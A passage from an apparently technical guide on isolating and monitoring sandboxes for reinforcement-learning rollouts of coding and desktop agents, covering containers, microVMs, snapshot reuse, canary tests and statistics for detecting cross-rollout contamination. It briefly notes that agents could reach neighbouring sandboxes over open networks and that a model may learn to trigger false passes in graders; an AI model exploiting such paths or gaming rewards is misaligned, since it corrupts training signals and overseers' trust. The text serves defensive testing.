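A stronger kernel boundary does not by itself stop rollouts from reaching each other over the network. The tutorial's example network policy lets sandboxes connect to any address except the cloud provider's metadata service, and its router accepts requests without authentication. Unless other rules block the traffic, one rollout might be able to send commands to another's sandbox, as in Amazon's early deployments.

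MicroVMs also need more memory, partly because the guest and the host may both cache the same file. In the BunshinRL tests by Huang and colleagues, the desktop environment and 16 copies of it took 10.0 GB in containers and 12.3 GB in AgentENV, which runs microVMs.

The microVMs were also slower when the CPUs were overloaded. When both systems replayed the same recorded actions, a round of desktop tasks took 1.2 times as long in AgentENV. The host's kernel schedules a microVM's virtual CPUs, and then the guest's kernel schedules about 40 processes on them. Unlike processes in a container, those processes can't use an idle CPU elsewhere on the host. An operator who moves rollouts into microVMs should therefore check that the tests still finish within their time limits.

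### Choosing by task

Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek describe four backends, which cover all of these boundaries except plain directories and gVisor. The person who writes the task chooses which one to use. Reusable containers, accessed through a service called FnCall, run short scripts, compilation and GPU programs. Ordinary containers handle software engineering and general tool use. MicroVMs handle security tasks and some computer-use tasks, and full virtual machines handle Android, other complete operating systems and heavy graphics.

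Amazon runs everything in containers that share the node's kernel, mainly for practical reasons. MicroVMs need either a physical machine or a cloud machine that supports nested virtual machines. gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that enforces Sandman's outgoing network rules, and Yan and colleagues haven't measured how much gVisor would slow their tasks. These reasons don't show that a shared kernel is safe.

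The two designs suggest a rule that starts from the task. The operator takes the first line that applies:

1. If the task needs Android, another non-Linux system or full graphics support, use a full virtual machine.
2. If it attacks software, needs control of a kernel or runs Docker itself, use a microVM.
3. If it runs arbitrary code next to other teams' jobs or valuable credentials, use a microVM where the machines support it. Otherwise use gVisor, after checking that the reference solutions still pass.
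4. If it edits and tests an ordinary Linux repository, use a container, and limit the number of rollouts on each kernel to what one crash may cost.
5. If it runs one short program and returns the output, use a container from a pool, with a new process and a private temporary directory each time.
6. If the agent can only call tools that the operator wrote, a private directory is enough.

The rule for desktops isn't strict. The BunshinRL experiments show that Linux desktop applications can also run in containers, provided the agent needs no special control over the system. The last line applies to the spreadsheet agents described earlier, except for the Python code they write.

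### Why resetting a repository is not enough

When a rollout ends, the operator can clean the sandbox in place, restore a saved copy, or delete it and create another. Cleaning is attractive because the packages and programs are already installed, and Git seems suitable for cleaning up after coding tasks. *git reset --hard* returns tracked files to a chosen commit, and *git clean* deletes untracked files.

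Both commands act only on the working files of one repository. Suppose an agent upgrades a system library, changes the package installer's settings in its home directory, and leaves a web server running. After both commands, its repository looks new, but the next agent gets the upgraded library and the changed settings. The server still holds its port and runs the first agent's code, which it loaded before the files were restored. Changes to Git hooks can also survive. Hooks are scripts that run at events such as a commit, and neither command removes them because Git keeps them in the repository's .git directory.

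Resetting can also remove too much, because some task images contain uncommitted edits that a reset deletes along with the agent's work. Six of the 23 tasks in a validation run of Amazon's grader had such edits. After the reset, a reused sandbox would match the commit but not the image from which other rollouts start.

These edits also caused an early version of Amazon's reuse check to miss some changes. The check looked only at Git status, which lists a file as modified whether it changed once or twice, so it couldn't detect further changes to files already edited in the image. Sandman now compares the files' contents.

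### Checked reuse of grading sandboxes

Sandman reuses a grading sandbox only after comparing it with a baseline recorded when the sandbox was new. The baseline covers Git hooks and settings, package records, environment variables, the time zone, running processes, and selected files in the system, home and temporary directories. Recording it takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. If Sandman can't undo the changes made during grading, or a second check fails, it deletes the sandbox. It also deletes every sandbox after eight uses.

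The median comparison takes 0.23 to 0.51 seconds and runs while no grading is waiting for the sandbox. How often reuse succeeds depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python repair tasks, 8 of 64,199 checks led to a fresh sandbox. On SWE-Gym, a training set of similar tasks, 593 of 2,505 checks did (23.7%), mostly because the tests had rebuilt compiled files or changed package records.

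With this check, the planted-residue test described at the start gave no wrong results across 86 task instances. By the usual 95% bound, up to 3.4% of instances could still be affected. By default, the baseline leaves out shared memory and installed files more than two directories deep, so an edit deep inside a package could survive. The baseline also can't reveal a fault that was already present when Sandman recorded it.

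For that reason Sandman also checks the results. It retires a sandbox that produces no verdict, or whose verdict contradicts an earlier one for the same patch and the same tests. In Amazon's trials this rule caught two of three faulty sandboxes early, but it also retired three healthy ones because their tests were flaky, sometimes passing and sometimes failing on the same code. The rule can't detect a fault when the patch has no earlier verdict. In a replay of 69,812 gradings it prevented three wrong labels and added 0.12% to the number of sandboxes created for SWE-Gym. A stricter version retired 135 healthy sandboxes and added 18.7%.

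Reusing sandboxes reduced the number Amazon created per grading by 29% compared with a pool of single-use sandboxes. But reused sandboxes keep their CPU and memory reserved between gradings. In replays of production records, they took up 2–60% more sandbox-hours than the single-use pool. Creating each sandbox on demand took up the fewest sandbox-hours.

In the one training comparison, Yan and colleagues trained six pairs of models for 150 steps, with and without a package of changes that included checked reuse. Models trained with the package solved 2.33 percentage points fewer held-out tasks (95% interval 0.43 to 4.22 fewer). The cause is unknown, because the package also changed the task set and the authentication, and its small pool made half of the gradings wait. Residue is an unlikely cause, since the team repeated every reused grading in a fresh sandbox and the four disagreements it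 reports involved flaky tests.

DeepSeek's FnCall service also reuses containers, but with only the best-effort cleanup mentioned earlier. This is reasonable for compiling code or judging a programming exercise, because short programs leave less behind than a test suite does. But a small set of containers serves a very large number of calls, so one background process that escapes the cleanup could slow many later calls or alter their results. An operator could add a lighter version of Amazon's check, for example by comparing the process list and the temporary directory after each call.

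### Replacing the sandbox

Using a new sandbox for every rollout and every grading avoids having to check whether a cleanup missed anything. Creating the sandboxes takes time, but Amazon's measurements suggest that the delay is small. In the training steps that Yan and colleagues traced, the learner spent at most 0.9% of its time waiting for new rollout sandboxes and 4.5–6.8% waiting for new grading sandboxes. The grading delay was larger partly because the learner can't use a rollout until it has a grade.

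A pool of unused sandboxes shortens that wait. In three pairs of training runs, it cut the median time to get a grading sandbox from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, but it reserved 2.46 times as much total CPU time as creating sandboxes on demand. It isn't clear from these runs whether training became faster after the first step. Amazon now creates sandboxes on demand by default.

The platform also has to replace sandboxes fast enough for the largest runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or about 41 per second on average. If each needed one sandbox for the agent and another for grading, the platform would have to create about 83 per second. DeepSeek sustains over 5,000 per second in one production unit, so this rate is achievable, but a smaller platform might not manage it.

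Deletions can be a bottleneck too. Before building Sandman, the Amazon team used a hosted code service with a default limit of 30 stop requests per second. When many rollouts ended together, stop requests reached about 117 per second, including retries, and rollouts timed out.

### Restoring files and memory together

Restoring a snapshot, or saved copy, of an environment can be faster than creating a new sandbox when the environment takes a long time to prepare. For example, loading a large project into a database or an editor may take minutes, and a snapshot preserves the result. The snapshot has to include the running processes as well as the files.

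*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) explains what happens when a system restores only the files or only the processes. If it restores only the files, a process left running may still have old file contents in memory that are no longer on disk. A test against a running web server could then pass because the server still has the previous agent's fix in memory. If the system restores only the processes, a database may resume with records in memory that don't match its data files, and its next write could corrupt those files.

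Many agent programs reset the repository with Git and restart the processes. Dong and colleagues measured a related approach that copies the files back, restarts the agent and repeats its earlier actions. Each restore took 14.2 seconds, of which copying files took only 4%, restarting and reloading took 45%, and repeating the actions took 51%.

DeltaBox instead saves only what has changed. In the repair tasks that Dong and colleagues traced, each step on average changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. To save the files, DeltaBox makes the current writable layer read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top, without closing any open files. To save the processes, it creates a frozen copy that shares unchanged memory with the original. It also writes the processes to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the frozen copy.

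DeltaBox saves the files and process state between two agent actions, so that both come from the same moment. When restoring, it switches to the saved files before letting the processes continue. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds but adds no delay, because it happens during the wait for the model's next action. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. Two systems that save whole microVMs were slower on the same kind of work. CubeSandbox took 840 milliseconds to save and 644 to restore, and E2B took 1,072 to save and 425 to restore.

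This speed matters mostly for methods that return to earlier points within an attempt. Ordinary training needs only one clean starting point per task, and DeltaBox can create up to 64 rollouts from it at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. A process copied this way runs on the same kernel as the original, so the rollouts share a failure domain.

Like a saved image layer, a snapshot carries over whatever an earlier agent left in it. Copies of one snapshot also start with the same secrets and the same random-number state in memory. Two copies might generate the same "random" name for a file on a shared server, or have the same access token, which would defeat the token's purpose. The platform should issue new tokens and random seeds after every restore, before the agent's first command.

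### Sharing memory and applications on purpose

Snapshots can also reduce the memory that many rollouts need, such as the 1 TB for 256 desktop rollouts mentioned earlier. BunshinRL does this by copying a running container. It briefly freezes the original, recreates its processes in new namespaces, and lets them share the original's memory copy-on-write. Each copy also gets a private writable file layer over a shared snapshot. Connections inside the container survive the copy, but BunshinRL closes connections to outside services because two rollouts can't share one client's connection to a remote server.

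On desktop tasks, BunshinRL's peak memory use was 30% lower than with CRIU, a Linux tool that saves processes to disk and restores each copy with its own memory. It was also 26% lower than with AgentENV's microVMs. Each additional desktop copy took about 0.5 GB, compared with 1.0 GB with CRIU. On shopping-website tasks, BunshinRL's peak memory use was 43% lower than with AgentENV.

The saving depends on how much memory each rollout changes. Rollouts share most of their memory at the start and less as they work, so total use can grow even when no rollout starts a new program. An operator who fills the host based on early measurements could run out of memory late in the episodes. Huang and colleagues showed that their workloads fit in memory, but they used web and desktop tasks on one server with 256 GB. Compiling a large project may write to far more memory.

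If a rollout begins with the same commands as an earlier one, BunshinRL can also skip them and give the rollout the earlier output and workspace. Together with running predicted commands ahead of time, this shortened a round of desktop rollouts from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes, and average rewards over five rounds were the same as without it.

Sharing stored results is a deliberate exception to the independence of rollouts. Suppose a test fails one time in five for reasons unrelated to the code. If eight rollouts run it separately, it will probably fail in one or two of them, but if they share a stored result, it will fail in all eight or in none. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that shared random outcomes can alter training updates. This can happen even when average rewards are equal, because such errors can change which actions get credit without changing the average. Sharing is safest for commands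 whose output never varies, such as listing the original files.

*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and shares the running applications themselves. For example, several rollouts can use one web server while each keeps its own database contents, login sessions and files in a private "state capsule". Every action carries the identity of its rollout, and the system uses this to look up the right capsule in a table.

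The design depends on one condition. If W_i is everything that rollout i can write to, then for any two rollouts:

W_i ∩ W_j = ∅

Isolation requires that no two rollouts can write to the same resource. To meet this condition, someone has to list every database, file, cache and background service that the task can change. Each rollout gets its own copy of anything the system can't divide safely.

With eight environments running at once, memory per environment fell from 2,103 to 464 MiB on one set of web tasks, from 1,745 to 190 MiB on another, and from 2,654 to 837 MiB on desktop tasks. Throughput rose by factors of 2.2, 6.2 and 3.1, respectively. During a reset, a late request from the old episode could reach the new one, so CUA-Sandbox stops new requests and waits for unfinished ones before it switches to a clean capsule. In 100 stress trials, this never mixed old and new state, whereas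 switching immediately mixed them every time.

The trials tested the switch but did not test whether neighbouring rollouts stay separate. The list of writable things could be incomplete, and the experiment on state outside the database used a read-only task. Even if the list were complete, a bug that keeps one user's data in the server's memory would break the separation. A crash of the shared server would also interrupt every rollout that uses it.

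Yan and colleagues ran four models on three benchmarks, and all twelve scores were higher with CUA-Sandbox than with Docker, one of them by ten percentage points (34.39% against 24.40%). They conclude that sharing preserves performance. But if the two environments behaved identically, Docker should have scored higher in some of the comparisons. The lighter system may cause fewer timeouts, but useful state left by another rollout would also raise scores, and success rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Until someone tests the separation with agents that write heavily, this design fits well-understood applications better than arbitrary code.

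### A worked choice for 1,000 rollouts

Suppose an operator wants to run 1,000 software-engineering rollouts at once, as 125 tasks with eight rollouts each. The tasks involve ordinary Linux repositories, so the operator would choose containers under the rule above. Each sandbox gets Amazon's allocation of 2 virtual CPUs and 8 GiB.

The operator also needs sandboxes for grading. In Du and colleagues' earlier timings, grading took about 4% as long as the agent's own work, so about 43 gradings would be running at any moment. Setting aside 64 sandboxes for grading, to allow for busy periods, brings the total to 1,064 sandboxes and 8.3 TiB of memory. The table compares four ways to house them, assuming the larger machines have 1.5 TB of memory, as in DeepSeek's microVM tests.

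| Arrangement | Machines | Sandboxes lost in a kernel crash | Sandboxes lost if a machine fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers with reserved memory, 21 per machine | 51 | Up to 21 | Up to 21 |
| MicroVMs with reserved memory on 1.5 TB machines | 7 | Normally 1 | Up to 152 |
| MicroVMs at DeepSeek's observed density | 2 | Normally 1 | Up to 532 |
| Containers at DeepSeek's observed density | 1 | Up to 1,064 if they share one virtual machine | 1,064 |

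The last two rows leave only 2.8 GB and 1.4 GB of physical memory per sandbox. That may be enough on average, since Amazon's sandboxes used little of the memory they reserved, but it leaves little margin if many test suites peak at once. Copying containers as BunshinRL does would take roughly 750 GB for the 125 groups if a coding rollout needed as much memory as one of BunshinRL's desktop environments, but this extrapolates from a different kind of task.

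Starting all 1,000 rollouts should take about half a minute if they share one image, and probably longer if they use 125 different images. Yan and colleagues tested three systems, using each to create 1,024 sandboxes of this size from a single image on 40 machines with more memory than the 21-sandbox type. The systems took between 32.0 and 35.6 seconds, including the image download.

After that, replacing every sandbox takes little time. At the median creation times given earlier (4.1 seconds with the image on the machine, 17.4 without), creating a rollout's two sandboxes takes 8 or 35 seconds in total. If a rollout lasts 17.4 minutes, the median lifetime of a DeepSeek container, that is 0.8% or 3.3% of its duration. The platform would create about two sandboxes per second, well within what Amazon's service has handled.

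On a cluster like Amazon's, the best choice is therefore the first row, with a fresh container for every rollout and every grading. It needs the most machines, but sandboxes there are cheap compared with the GPUs they serve. An operator who already owns large physical machines could reasonably choose the seven machines with microVMs. Whether to spread each task's eight rollouts across them or keep the rollouts together should then depend on which failures are more common. Either way, the few tasks that involve attacking a kernel or running Docker should use microVMs from the start.

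## Testing for contamination and monitoring for it

An operator who has chosen an isolation boundary still has to check that it holds on the machines that will run the training. The tests that need the fewest resources come first because they catch faults that would look like interference in later tests.

### Checking tasks and settings before training

A task can produce false rewards even when its rollout runs alone on the host. Before training, the operator should grade each task's reference solution, which must pass, and an empty patch, which must fail. Yan and colleagues at Amazon grade each patch twice in fresh sandboxes, and also in reused ones if the training run will reuse them. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, or at most 140 for 1,000 tasks.

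Two of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified passed with an empty patch, so an agent could have earned the reward without changing anything. Du and colleagues found that the grader itself applied the reference patch in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected. Submitting an empty patch should expose this fault too, because the grader would pass it.

Other tasks have valid tests whose results depend on sandbox conditions. Yan and colleagues varied eight settings: CPU quota, available cores, memory limit, outgoing network access, user account, shared memory, time zone, and the seed for Python's hashing, which can change the order of items in a set. They graded every reference solution twice under each of 16 combinations, chosen to separate the effects of individual settings. Of the 500 solutions, 481 received stable verdicts, and 15 received verdicts that changed with the conditions, all for the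 network-dependent and CPU-dependent tasks mentioned earlier. Two more failed consistently because of their images, and two were flaky. In SWE-Gym, the verdict depended on the conditions for 115 of 2,401 tasks (4.8%).

Such a task is still usable if every sandbox runs it under the same conditions. Amazon's Sandman therefore runs a probe inside the sandbox before grading to compare the actual settings with the declared ones. The probe covers network access, cores, CPU quota, memory limit, user, time limit, hash seed and time zone. When the team deliberately declared wrong time limits and hash seeds, the probe rejected them in all 240 sandboxes. That trial covered only two of the eight settings, and the probe can't verify a setting that nobody declared.

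These checks also use stored patches, so they don't test whether the trainer extracts an agent's changes correctly. An agent's patch may depend on conditions that don't affect the reference solution. For example, some agents installed stub packages, and the verdicts on their patches depended on which user ran the tests. A short training run tests more of the system. In 165 of the 640 gradings in Amazon's 20-step check, the grader had to undo edits that came with the task's image before the agent's patch would apply.

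### Planting markers

The next test is to find paths between sandboxes. The operator starts several sandboxes on one host, plants a unique random string (a canary) in each, and searches for it from all the others. Each sandbox should have a different canary for each place that might leak, such as the temporary directory, the package cache, a process name, a local web server and any outside service that accepts writes. Finding a canary then shows which sandbox it came from and by which route.

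Ordinary words make poor markers. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software agents that work over several sessions, searched its records for hidden material and got hits on strings such as "1-based", which also appeared in text the agent was allowed to see. A long random string avoids this. The search program needs to store its list of markers outside the sandboxes, or it will find its own list.

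Finding no contamination is weak evidence unless the test could have detected it. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) show how to check this in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. They started two containers with mini-SWE-agent, a small coding-agent program, and Docker put both on its default network. One container served three freshly generated markers, and the other received all three exactly. The receiver couldn't read the markers before the sender published them, so it had no copy of its own. Turning off the receiver's network blocked the transfer.

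Wu and colleagues also tested Harbor, a framework that creates a separate network for each session. The other container couldn't read the sender's marker. The sender could, so the marker service was working and the network had blocked the other container's read.

In the mini-SWE-agent test, the team gave the receiver the sender's address, so the result shows that a path exists but not that an agent would find it. An operator should also supply the address when testing, because agents may find one that the test program would miss.

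The operator should rerun the marker test after replacing the sandboxes, to catch data left by the old ones, and after every change to an image, mount or network rule. *DreamBench-SWE* stores the output of its isolation test with its results, because an earlier leak showed that a field reading "0 contamination" couldn't be trusted. If isolation is unavailable, the run records a failure and does not start an unprotected agent.

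Marker tests cover only the places someone thought to search. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes an evaluation kit for small coding agents. Every version of the kit's sandbox software passed every marker test, but attack tests found serious weaknesses. Markers also can't detect contention for shared resources.

### Running a destructive neighbour

The operator can test what a badly behaved rollout can do to others by writing a fixed script that causes as much damage as possible. One rollout runs this script beside harmless rollouts that repeat simple tasks with known results.

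| Destructive action | What the harmless rollouts do | Signs of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Write until the disk is full, then create many tiny files | Write a file and read it back | Write errors, missing data |
| Use memory until the kernel intervenes | Query a small database | A killed process, slow answers |
| Kill every visible process | Run a web server and request a page each second | A missed response |
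| Delete or edit every reachable package cache | Install a package and compare its files with known copies | Failed installs, changed files |
| Start processes until Linux refuses | Start a short command each second | Commands that don't start |
| Print without end | Run a command with known output | Late or incomplete output |

Each harmful action needs its own run on a clean host, since a full disk can hide the effect of a deleted cache. The harmless rollouts should first run beside an idle neighbour to record how long their tasks normally take. The operator also has to confirm that the damage took place, because if a typo stops the disk-filling script early, the harmless rollouts will look well protected.

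A deliberately weak setup, in which two rollouts run in plain directories and share a cache, is a useful comparison. If the test reports no interference there, the test is faulty. After each action, a new rollout should start on the same host to show whether any damage remains.

This test should run on a host, and preferably a cluster, with no live training. An evaluation at Amazon that created sandboxes too quickly disrupted a shared cluster service and affected other teams' jobs. Yan and colleagues stopped a later placement experiment after two of its twelve planned parts because of a rule they had set in advance about failures in other users' jobs.

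Published tests cover only some kinds of contamination. Amazon planted residue for later rollouts to find, and DeepSeek measured how background load slowed a chess program, but neither tested what happens when a neighbouring rollout fills the disk or deletes a cache. A destructive script also tests only the actions it includes. If an action causes no harm in ten repetitions, the operator can be 95% confident only that it causes harm less than about a quarter of the time.

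### Replaying commands alone and on a packed host

Ordinary neighbouring rollouts may interfere less visibly, for example by making a few more test suites time out. To measure this, the operator records the commands from real rollouts and replays them without the model, first with one rollout on the host and then with the host as full as it will be in training. Because the commands are the same each time, the model's choices can't explain any difference between the two runs.

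The replay should keep the original pauses spent waiting for the model's next action, since removing them would make the host much busier than in training. Some rollouts should also start together, so that their setup and test phases coincide. The operator compares the exit status, output and duration of each command, then compares the changed files and the verdict at the end. The comparison has to ignore dates, process numbers and temporary names, which differ every time. Running every sequence alone twice identifies other outputs that vary without neighbours.

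*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for coding agents, compares verdicts from parallel and sequential trials. Eight workers ran trials at the same time in separate containers, and all 156 verdicts that had a sequential counterpart matched it. The paper concludes that its isolation is sufficient to prevent contamination. But even if the 156 comparisons are independent, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 1.9% at 95% confidence. A test with eight workers is also weak evidence about a host with hundreds of sandboxes.

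The number of replays depends on how small an effect the operator wants to detect. Let p₁ be the failure rate alone and p₂ the rate on a packed host. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each arm of the test needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 replays per arm, calculated as 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004.

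The formula assumes that every replay is independent. Replays on one host are not, because a slow disk or a full cache can affect them all. If the operator assigns whole hosts to an arm, with m replays on each, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

ρ is the correlation between results on the same host. With 50 replays per host and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and each arm needs about 3,900 replays on 79 hosts. The table applies the same assumptions to other effects.

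| Rise in failure rate | Replays per arm if independent | Replays per arm with 50 per host | Hosts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 13,200 | 264 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 3,900 | 79 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 | 1,290 | 26 |
| 2% to 10% | 130 | 460 | 10 |

An operator with few hosts can run both arms on each host, in random order. Permanent differences between machines then affect both arms equally, but a fault that lasts only one session still affects every replay in that session. The replays should also include many different tasks, because 1,140 repetitions of ten command sequences mostly measure those ten sequences.

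Replays can't show how an agent would respond to a fault, because they run the next recorded command whatever happens. An agent that sees a failed install may try again and solve the task, or may change its plan and fail. The test therefore measures how often neighbouring rollouts change what happens in the sandbox, but gives only a rough estimate of how often they would change a reward.

### Ordinary variation between runs

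Comparing the success rates of live agents on quiet and packed hosts would include those responses, but the agents' own variation can easily hide the effect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation with 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified. They ran all 500 tasks ten times with each combination of three models, two agent programs and two settings for output randomness.

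The lowest and highest scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same agent can easily differ by four points, so a drop from 31% to 28% on a packed host would not be evidence of interference.

Repeated runs of the same task still varied at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next token. In one pair, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then different words. It searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and only the second run solved the task. One cause is that the serving software processes requests in batches, and batch size can slightly alter the calculation. Load from other rollouts could therefore change what an agent writes even if the sandboxes were perfectly separate.

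Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs per agent at the median variation, or 4,500 rollouts each. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs per agent. These figures come from evaluating fixed models. During training, the model also changes from step to step, which makes a small effect even harder to detect.

Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. *SaaS-Bench* rules out the environment as a cause because every run began from an identical state. Identical starting states exclude residue inside the environment, but a slow server or a busy host can still affect a run after it starts.

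Some apparent randomness comes from infrastructure. Du and colleagues evaluated the same starting model four times, at different levels of load on the model servers, and the scores spanned 2.4 points. When they counted only the tasks that had run, the span fell to 0.8 points. Operators should therefore report the share of lost rollouts beside every score before treating the remaining difference as noise.

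### What to record with every reward

No test before training can reproduce every combination of neighbours, so the trainer also has to keep enough information to find interference afterwards.

| Record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Host, and when its kernel last started | Faulty machines and unnoticed restarts |
| Start and end of the agent's work and of grading | Rollouts that overlapped, and slow stages |
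| Other sandboxes on the host during that time | A neighbour that appears beside many failures |
| Exact image and cache version | Faults that spread through shared software |
| CPU, memory and disk pressure | Timeouts and killed processes caused by contention |
| Whether the sandbox was new or reused | Residue from an earlier rollout |
| Reason the rollout ended, with retries and the full error | Infrastructure failures recorded as wrong answers |

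Linux can report pressure for each control group, which is the share of time in which processes waited for CPU, memory or disk. Pressure is more useful than usage because a processor can be 90% busy without delaying any process. The trainer should record pressure separately for grading, since an average over a long rollout would hide a short peak during the tests. If the agent and the grader use different sandboxes, the trainer needs a complete record for each.

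Incomplete error messages can hide the cause of a failure. In one Amazon campaign, 39,834 of 40,039 sandbox failures had the same general server error, and the log kept only the first line of each message. Yan and colleagues found the likely cause, an unreachable cluster service, in a sample of complete error reports, but couldn't confirm it for every failure. In another case, a sandbox with a faulty test program produced several wrong results, and the system deleted it before anyone could inspect it. Keeping a few suspicious sandboxes for inspection would avoid this.

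A more detailed log can record what each command did. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, describes recording the processes, file changes and network connections that follow each tool call. An operator who finds an altered package file can then look up which rollout changed it. The recorder has to run outside the agent's control, and with thousands of rollouts the operator may need to limit recording to shared paths and services.

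The records should also show whether the trainer received what the sandbox sent. Gou and Lu recorded data at each simulated environment and at the trainer, then compared the two records step by step. In some tests, they replaced one environment's data with data from the next, as could happen if a reply reached the wrong rollout. The comparison detected and located the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they used it. On one of the control tasks, it added a median of 3% to training time. A coding system could do the same by storing a short fingerprint of every command's output on both sides. This check can't detect that another rollout has already changed a file inside the sandbox, because both records would contain the same misleading output.

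### Finding failures that cluster

Random failures should be spread fairly evenly over hosts and time, once the operator allows for task difficulty. Interference is more likely to cluster, but averages can hide the clustering and make the problem look widespread. In another Amazon campaign, 27 of the 39 training runs obtained 99.7% of the sandboxes they requested. The other 12 encountered failures in a shared service, and their repeated retries inflated the number of failed attempts, so only 69.5% of all attempts to start an agent session obtained a sandbox.

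To find a cluster of failures, the operator estimates how often each task normally fails, then compares the expected and actual failures on each host in each hour. Suppose 50 rollouts on one host are expected to produce 25 failures but produce 40. If their results are independent, the standard deviation is about 3.5, so the excess is more than four standard deviations. Monitoring 100 hosts for a day involves 2,400 comparisons, of which about 55 would exceed two standard deviations by chance and hardly any would exceed four.

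The comparison has to be within tasks because the scheduler may send certain tasks to hosts that already hold their images, and if those tasks are hard, the hosts would otherwise look faulty. If a task's whole group ran on one host, the operator has to compare it with earlier attempts at the same task, which can mislead if the model has since improved.

Failures may also rise with the number of neighbours or with CPU pressure, but this doesn't prove that the neighbours caused them, because long rollouts run alongside more neighbours and may also be attempts at harder tasks. A small experiment during training can separate the effect of neighbours from that of task difficulty. The operator allows fewer sandboxes on some randomly chosen hosts, assigns rollouts to hosts at random, and compares the results. The calculation for whole hosts applies here too, so a handful of machines won't reveal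 a small effect.

Successful rollouts need checking too. If siblings on the same host submit identical patches more often than siblings on different hosts, they may have shared a file. Short fixes often match by coincidence, so comparing the same-host and different-host rates is more informative than counting matches alone.

Monitoring can also rule out infrastructure faults as the cause of a training collapse. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050. Around the collapse, setup failures never exceeded 1.6% of rollouts, and records showed that the agents had stopped using their tools.

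### Regrading a sample

The operator can check the rewards by grading a sample of patches again in fresh sandboxes on a quiet host. In an Amazon experiment with reused sandboxes, 3,642 of 3,646 verdicts matched a second grading. Three of the four disagreements came from the sandbox with the faulty test program and one from a flaky test. For patches first graded in fresh sandboxes, all 2,103 verdicts matched.

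The sample of rollouts to regrade needs both passes and failures. Part of it should be random, to estimate the overall error rate, and part should target rollouts with high pressure or failing neighbours. If 1% of verdicts are wrong and a second grading would correct them, regrading 300 rollouts at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong verdict. Grading takes so little of the average rollout's time that regrading one in ten would add only about 0.4% to the total, plus the time to create the sandboxes.

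Regrading can correct an error in the first grading, but not one that arose while the agent was working. If a neighbour changed a library and the agent wrote a bad patch in response, the patch will fail regrading too. The operator can look for such cases by replaying the agent's commands in a clean sandbox and comparing the outputs with the originals. Replaying takes more compute than regrading, and ordinary differences in output will cause some false alarms.

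False passes are the hardest to find because many of them recur when the patch is regraded. A patch copied from another rollout works in any sandbox. If a library that another rollout repaired is still in a shared package mirror, the same bad patch will pass again in a fresh sandbox that uses the mirror. Regrading should therefore use a clean cache and no shared writable services.

Weak tests cause repeated false passes too. Before the Amazon team introduced its check, one of its campaigns trained on the two tasks that pass with an empty patch. When the team later applied stronger tests, 19.0–22.9% of the passes on those tasks proved wrong. These false passes made up less than 0.4% of the campaign's rewards, so they would barely have affected an overall error rate. Finding such errors takes stronger tests or a person who reads the patches, and both are worth using on tasks whose success rate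 rises unusually fast.

All these tests can miss rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one sandbox in 10,000. A set of 1,140 replays has only an 11% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 replays. Amazon's training runs averaged about 26,000 sandboxes each, so the fault would occur two or three times in a typical run. Two or three wrong rewards hardly matter, but a fault that crashes a shared kernel can end many rollouts each time it occurs, and a model may learn to cause a rare false pass more often. The operator should therefore repeat the replays during training, with commands recorded from the current model.

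## Deciding what to do with affected episodes

When monitoring finds a fault, the operator has to decide whether the model should still learn from the affected episodes. This depends on whether the fault changed the agent's work or only the grading, and on whether the agent caused the fault.

Some episodes need no action. If an agent sees a failed install, tries again and solves the task, its reward is correct. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes adding failed commands, missing packages and truncated output to training data so that the model learns to work through them.

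### Options after a fault

In the earlier example, four of eight rollouts solve a task, but the tests for one correct solution time out because the host is busy. The table shows the advantages under each treatment.

| Treatment | Affected rollout | Other three successes | Four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Score it zero | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Drop it from the update | None | +1.15 | −0.87 |
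| Rerun it, and the new attempt succeeds | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rerun it, and the new attempt fails | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Regrade its saved patch | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Drop the whole group | None | None | None |

Dropping the episode avoids training the model against a correct solution and leaves the other advantages close to their correct values. If all eight rollouts had succeeded, dropping one would leave seven equal rewards, and the group would rightly produce no update. But if the affected rollout had been the only success, dropping it would leave seven failures, and the group would provide no training signal.

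The trainer also has to decide how much the remaining episodes count. *iCoder-27B* describes dividing the loss by the number of valid episodes, so each one counts slightly more. Du and colleagues' formula for LEGO-RL divides by the full group size, so each episode keeps its normal weight and the task as a whole counts for less.

Rerunning an affected episode replaces it but takes the compute of a full attempt. The rerun should use a different host, and the trainer should limit the number of retries, because a task that makes agents crash the kernel every time can end the rollouts on another host with each retry. Resuming from a point before the fault avoids repeating some of the work. According to Zhou and colleagues, this requires the logged exchange with the model, the files and the state of running programs, all saved at the same moment. That moment must also come before the contamination,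 or the resumed rollout will still have the contaminated files, such as a library that a neighbouring rollout edited.

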